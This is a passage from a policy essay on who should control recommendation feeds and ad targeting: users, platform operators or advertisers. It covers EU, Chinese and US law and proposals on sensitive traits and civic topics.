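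A platform can comply with both articles without offering topic settings, but if it does offer them, it arguably has to list them. Instagram's system card left out Your Algorithm in June 2026, though Meta could have mentioned it in its terms.

Article 17 applies to demotion, one of the operator's own controls. When a platform demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, it must tell the author, give the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automation. The article doesn't cover boosts, so it would not require TikTok to disclose that staff had "heated" a video.

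The strictest rules apply to advertising. Platforms may not show people adverts based on profiling that uses the sensitive categories in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, even if they consent. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. The largest platforms must also keep a public archive of adverts that records the main parameters used to include or exclude groups.

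The GDPR covers every use of this data, not only adverts, but it allows exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a trait indirectly. The case concerned a partner's name, which could reveal someone's sexual orientation. By that ruling, TikTok's record of who watched LGBT videos could count as sensitive, even though it showed only what they watched. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a label such as a radio station, which is only correlated with ethnicity.

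The two laws also require companies to inform people at different times. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, notes that the DSA's explanation may reach people after a company has used their data, whereas the GDPR requires notice when the company collects it.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A commercial camera that identified customers' ethnicity would be an obvious target. But the ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images, and it makes an exception for some police uses. The Act's example of permitted sorting is by hair or eye colour and doesn't mention skin colour, so it's unclear whether the Act allows a search like IBM's.

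The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, bans apps that create fake nude images and postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review. Neither change affects the ban on biometric sorting. The DSA also remains in force, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex (2026), and a correction published in March 2026 doesn't concern its English text.

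A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may target people online only with data they provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising, and it may not profile them by sensitive traits. Meta responded by ending political adverts in the EU.

The table simplifies the position in the EU.

| Holder | Ordinary interest | Sensitive trait | Civic topic |
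|---|---|---|---|
| User | Platforms may offer a control but don't have to | Platforms may offer a control, but storing the choice usually needs explicit consent | Platforms may offer a control, but a stored choice may reveal political opinions |
| Operator | May adjust, but must disclose the main parameters | May not use the data unless an exception applies | May adjust, but must disclose the main parameters and, if very large, assess risks to society |
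| Advertiser | May target adults | May not target through profiling | May target political adverts only with data given and agreed for that purpose |

### What regulators have enforced

So far, enforcement on feeds has mostly concerned the option of a feed without profiling. A Dutch court ordered Meta to make this option easy to reach and to stop switching people back to the personalised feed, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. The court called the switching a "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from a choice.

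On May 5, 2026, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced two similar inquiries into Meta, which it oversees because the company has its European base in Ireland (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). One concerns whether people can easily find and change their choice of feed, and the other whether the design manipulates them. The digital rights network EDRi and other organisations filed the complaint behind the case in April 2025, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026).

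Meta denies a breach and says it announced the option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*. Tech Policy Press' *Ireland moves deeper into DSA oversight with new Meta dark patterns probe* (2026) estimates that a fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, or $12 billion, for each violation.

Regulators have also begun to challenge personalised feeds. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published in July, lists highly personalised recommendations among the problems, alongside infinite scroll and autoplay. In November, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the EU had told TikTok to change its feed. Both cases concern a feed's overall effect, and neither would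 give users a way to adjust a particular topic.

No regulator appears to have penalised a platform under the DSA for using sensitive data in adverts. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target members by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive traits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for an inadequate advert archive. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes its latest case on Meta's adverts, which is about scams.

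### China's right to delete a tag

China's rules come closest to giving users a legal right to named concept controls. Since March 1, 2022, Article 17 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by DigiChina, 2022) has required services to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and to let them choose or delete the tags behind those recommendations. A person whose profile contains the tag "gambling" can therefore demand a way to remove it. The article doesn't specify how much the feed must change afterwards.

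Article 10 bars companies from using keywords for unlawful or harmful information as tags. An earlier draft also banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped those words. Fines for breaking Article 10 or Article 17 range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. No penalty under Article 17 appears to have drawn much attention outside China.

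The rules also give the state a form of control by requiring services to promote "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places such as front pages and lists of popular searches. The government can therefore influence which civic topics appear at the top of the screen, even though users may delete tags such as one for celebrity gossip.

### American civil-rights and feed laws

US federal civil-rights law regulates certain markets, such as housing, employment and credit, rather than certain data. Its bans on discrimination in those markets apply whether an advertiser or a platform's model chooses the audience. An advertiser of running shoes has much more freedom to choose its audience.

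The main enforcement action against a platform was the Meta housing case, and court supervision under it ended in June 2026. Federal enforcement against unintended discrimination has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice harms a group and intent need not be proved. Skewed advert delivery often fits that description. States and private plaintiffs can still sue.

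State laws on feeds mostly concern children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for under-18s. Robert Diab, a law professor writing in Tech Policy Press, points out that these laws restrict feeds based on information about the user but still allow an algorithm that shows every teenager the same inflammatory posts. A 2025 proposal in New York would have let users of all ages opt out of social media algorithms (Bloomberg Law, *NY Bill Would Make Social Media Algorithms Optional for Users*, 2025).

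Minnesota has gone furthest on named preferences. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) took effect on July 1, 2025, and its section on ranking, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires only disclosure. A platform must explain how it assesses users' expressed preferences and how much weight it gives them compared with other signals. It must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the effect on how much content people saw that matched their preferences. Tech and Social Cohesion describes the law as requiring accessible controls for users, which goes further than the ranking section does.

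Full compliance with the act would show whether a request or later behaviour takes priority, which was Trattner's question, and whether topic sliders work. Meta announced Dear Algo and Facebook's topic controls after the act took effect. Neither announcement included the required explanation, but the act lets a platform post it elsewhere on its website. The act exempts search engines and shops without user-generated content.

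Another Minnesota law, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, bans feeds based on personal information for children aged 15 or under. A request made during the current session doesn't count as personal information, so a 14-year-old could ask for pottery videos, but the platform would probably break the law if it still used that request the next day. The law does allow a stored setting that blocks age-inappropriate content, so it is more permissive about lasting requests to see less of something than about lasting requests to see more.

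### Should platforms have to obey the user?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), a template for state legislators, would require platforms to let people state clearly which types of items they want recommended or blocked, and to take "all reasonable steps" to make the results match. Platforms could not give people who used the setting worse service or charge them higher prices. Users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation.

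Tech and Social Cohesion describes a case from a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, in which a Facebook user with health anxiety pressed a "less of this" button more than 100 times but kept seeing distressing medical content. This is one person's experience, but it is hard to see why a company should be free to offer such a button and then ignore the requests users make with it.

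The bill would also make platforms test each change to a recommender by keeping some users on the old version for at least 12 months. They would have to publish the results and pay for an independent audit. Companies rarely run such experiments for more than three months, so the longer tests could reveal slow effects that they now miss.

The duty to obey has two weak points. First, if someone asks for fewer cooking videos, a court would have to decide how many are too many. Damages for 100,000 successful claims would be at least $500 million, so a cautious platform might block everything close to a topic, including videos the person would find useful. Second, the bill has no explicit exception for requests that harm the person making them, such as a constant demand for dieting videos, although a judge might decide that obeying these is not "reasonable".

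Legislators have introduced all or part of the bill in Alabama, Illinois and Minnesota, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. None of the three states appears to have enacted it.

Withrow and Weissmann argue against most of these mandates on free speech grounds in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. If ranking is speech, a law that dictates how platforms rank posts also dictates their speech. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that when platforms decide which posts to display and in what order, "they are making expressive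 choices".

The Court sent both cases back to lower courts and did not rule on laws that give users a choice. Diab argues that such laws interfere less, because the platform can still offer its own feed to everyone who wants it. That seems right for an alternative feed, but it is harder to apply to a duty to obey users' settings, which would change the platform's own ranking for anyone who moved a slider. Still, the platform would be following its reader's wishes rather than the government's, which makes such a duty less like a law forcing a newspaper to print a reply.

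Withrow and Weissmann also object that feeds without personal data can be useless, since a hiking app that ignores location can't suggest nearby trails. This is a fair criticism of off switches, but it supports named controls, which keep the personalisation and let the user direct it. They want lawmakers to look for ways to "empower" users, and they welcome outside software that lets people choose their own moderation.

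**Outside providers.** In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed software called middleware. The platform would keep hosting the posts, and users would choose another company to filter, label or rank them. It is meant to take power from the operator. With a slider, Instagram still decides what counts as "stressful news", whereas a middleware user could choose a provider whose definition they trust.

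This works technically on Bluesky, but posts there are mostly public. On Facebook, a provider would need access to posts that people had shared only with friends and had not agreed to share with the provider. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside firm misused data obtained through Facebook's connections for other apps. A middleware company would also learn its customers' interests and become one more holder of the labels. Providers need income too, and one that sold adverts would have the same reason as the platforms to maximise engagement.

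Most people won't choose a provider or open a settings panel. Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 legal settlements and court orders, including some against tobacco and technology companies, to advise on lawsuits over social media. They conclude that most users keep whatever a company switches on by default and that few activate optional tools. They therefore recommend banning harmful designs or changing defaults first, and reject remedies that depend mainly on consent. Collins (2021), in *The Privacy Debate Reveals How Big Tech's "Transparency and User Control" Arguments*, likewise calls the illusion of control an unworkable basis for regulation.

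Chapman and colleagues still want user controls, but only if companies prove they work. Companies would have to show that the harm measurably falls among people who use the control, not just that the menu exists.

Better defaults also need information from users. Under the model bill, a platform would have to set its default feed to serve people's long-term wishes, which it would learn from surveys and stated preferences. The settings of the few who use a panel could therefore improve the feed for those who never open it. But these few may not be typical. If they are mostly news enthusiasts, their choices are a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

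### Ordinary interests

The arguments about user controls depend on the concept and on who holds the control, but the positions above mostly treat all user controls alike.

For an interest such as running or pottery, the user has the best claim to adjust the control. Only the user knows when they have had enough, and they can easily reverse a mistake. But an ordinary interest, such as dieting or betting, can harm some people. A platform can openly refuse such a request, or it can make the request expire, as Threads does with all requests. An outside audit is the most useful safeguard for these controls because the most likely failure is a slider that does almost nothing.

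Operators can't avoid weighting ordinary interests, because every ranking favours something. Some adjustments help users, such as correcting for popularity bias. But viewers can mistake an operator's favouritism for relevance, as happened when TikTok staff manually boosted, or "heated", chosen videos. Operators should log every manual boost, with its reason and end date, and label boosted posts for viewers.

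Advertisers also have a reasonable claim. A company that sells hiking boots wants to reach hikers, people wrongly labelled as hikers lose little, and advertising income pays for the service. The main danger is a label that acts as a proxy for a sensitive trait, so platforms should test for this, at least in adverts for homes, jobs and credit.

A minimum audience size helps stop advertisers from testing for one person's trait, but only if the platform also avoids reporting exact audience sizes. Suppose the minimum is 1,000. An advertiser could upload a list of exactly 1,000 other people, then add "this person, if they like betting". An exact audience size of 1,001 would reveal that the person likes betting. Rounding makes this harder, but an advertiser can vary the length of the list to find where the rounded figure changes. Random noise gives better protection, provided the advertiser can't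 repeat the query and average the noise away.

### Sensitive traits

Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images, is a hard case for a ban on controls over sensitive traits. It lets people narrow some beauty searches by skin tone and some fashion searches by body type. Without the skin tone filter, a woman with dark skin who searches for make-up ideas may get mostly pictures of pale faces, because popular images dominate the results. She chooses the filter herself, and it helps her find ideas that suit her.

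Pinterest's filter is technically similar to the skin-colour search that IBM developed with New York police footage. In both, software estimates the skin tone of people in images and returns the images that match. But a Pinterest user is looking for a make-up style in pictures that people generally posted for others to see, while a police officer is looking for a person who didn't choose to appear in the footage. Banning the classifier would stop both uses, but a rule about who may search which images, and for what purpose, could treat them differently.

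Skin-tone controls still call for caution because a skin-tone choice is close to a statement about race, and a record of those choices would be as sensitive as TikTok's viewing records. The classifier may also make more mistakes on some skin tones. The best safeguard is not to store the choice, or to store it only on the user's device, and never to use it for adverts. Without storage, the user must select her skin tone again each time, but she could decide for herself whether to save it.

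Ideally, nobody would have to declare their skin tone to get useful results. Pinterest has also used skin-tone estimates to diversify results by default, which helps people who never find the filter and doesn't require a record of any user's skin tone. But many pictures on a mixed page still won't suit a particular user, so the filter remains useful.

An operator's strongest reason to handle sensitive traits is to check its system for bias. The AI Act contains a narrow exception for using such data to detect and correct bias. But records made for this purpose can leak, or staff can reuse them, as employees feared at TikTok. An independent body could hold the estimates of these traits, report only totals with added noise, and delete the individual records afterwards. It should log every access. An operator should not use the same estimates to decide what each person sees unless that person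 has asked for it.

Third parties have the weakest claim, even though some have good motives. A clinic that screens for sickle cell disease, for example, can place its advert beside videos about the disease instead of targeting people by trait. This requires a label on the video but no profile of the viewer, and the EU's ban allows it. The advert reaches fewer people this way, because many of those at risk never watch such videos.

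Police searches need different limits. A minimum audience size would be useless because officers are trying to find one person. The law could instead allow searches by appearance only for reported crimes with a witness description, and require outside checks of the logs.

### Civic topics

People have good reasons to want control over politics in their feeds. Milli and colleagues found that users wanted fewer of the political tweets that engagement ranking chose. But someone who mutes all politics may miss a change in voting rules, and someone who mutes only one side gets a distorted picture of it. A platform could let essential notices through, such as polling dates, and allow muting only by whole topic, not by party. The ban on muting parties is debatable, because people are free to choose a partisan newspaper. Having mutes expire after a short time might be a better compromise, since people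 would have to reconsider them after an election. Saved mute settings also reveal political opinions, so the platform should not share them with advertisers or campaigns.

The operator's control over civic topics has the most serious consequences. Diab's main concern is that no private company should be able to sway an election by changing what millions of people see. But a ban on adjustment would have stopped Facebook from removing the extra weight on angry reactions, a change that reduced misinformation. Any ranking, including one by date, gives some subjects an advantage.

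A better safeguard is a public log of changes to civic topics that records the size of each change, the reason for it and the test results. Approved researchers could then check the log against feeds. Spammers might exploit the most detailed entries, so a platform could delay publishing those but give them to an auditor immediately. Withrow and Weissmann warn that governments could use such audits to pressure platforms over lawful speech. This is a real danger, since China's rules combine rights for users with an instruction to promote official values. Audits should therefore check whether the platform described its changes truthfully, and leave the choice of views to the platform and its users.

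Political campaigns also have a case for targeting. A small party can't afford to reach everyone, and a group campaigning about a local hospital has little reason to pay for viewers 300 miles away. But targeting also lets a campaign tell each group something different, or leave out those likely to disagree, as the European Commission's adverts on X apparently did. Targeting by location and language is enough for many legitimate campaigns. A public archive of excluded groups would let journalists and opponents see whom a campaign left out. Campaigns could also buy space beside posts about a proposal, where the proposal's opponents would see the advert too.
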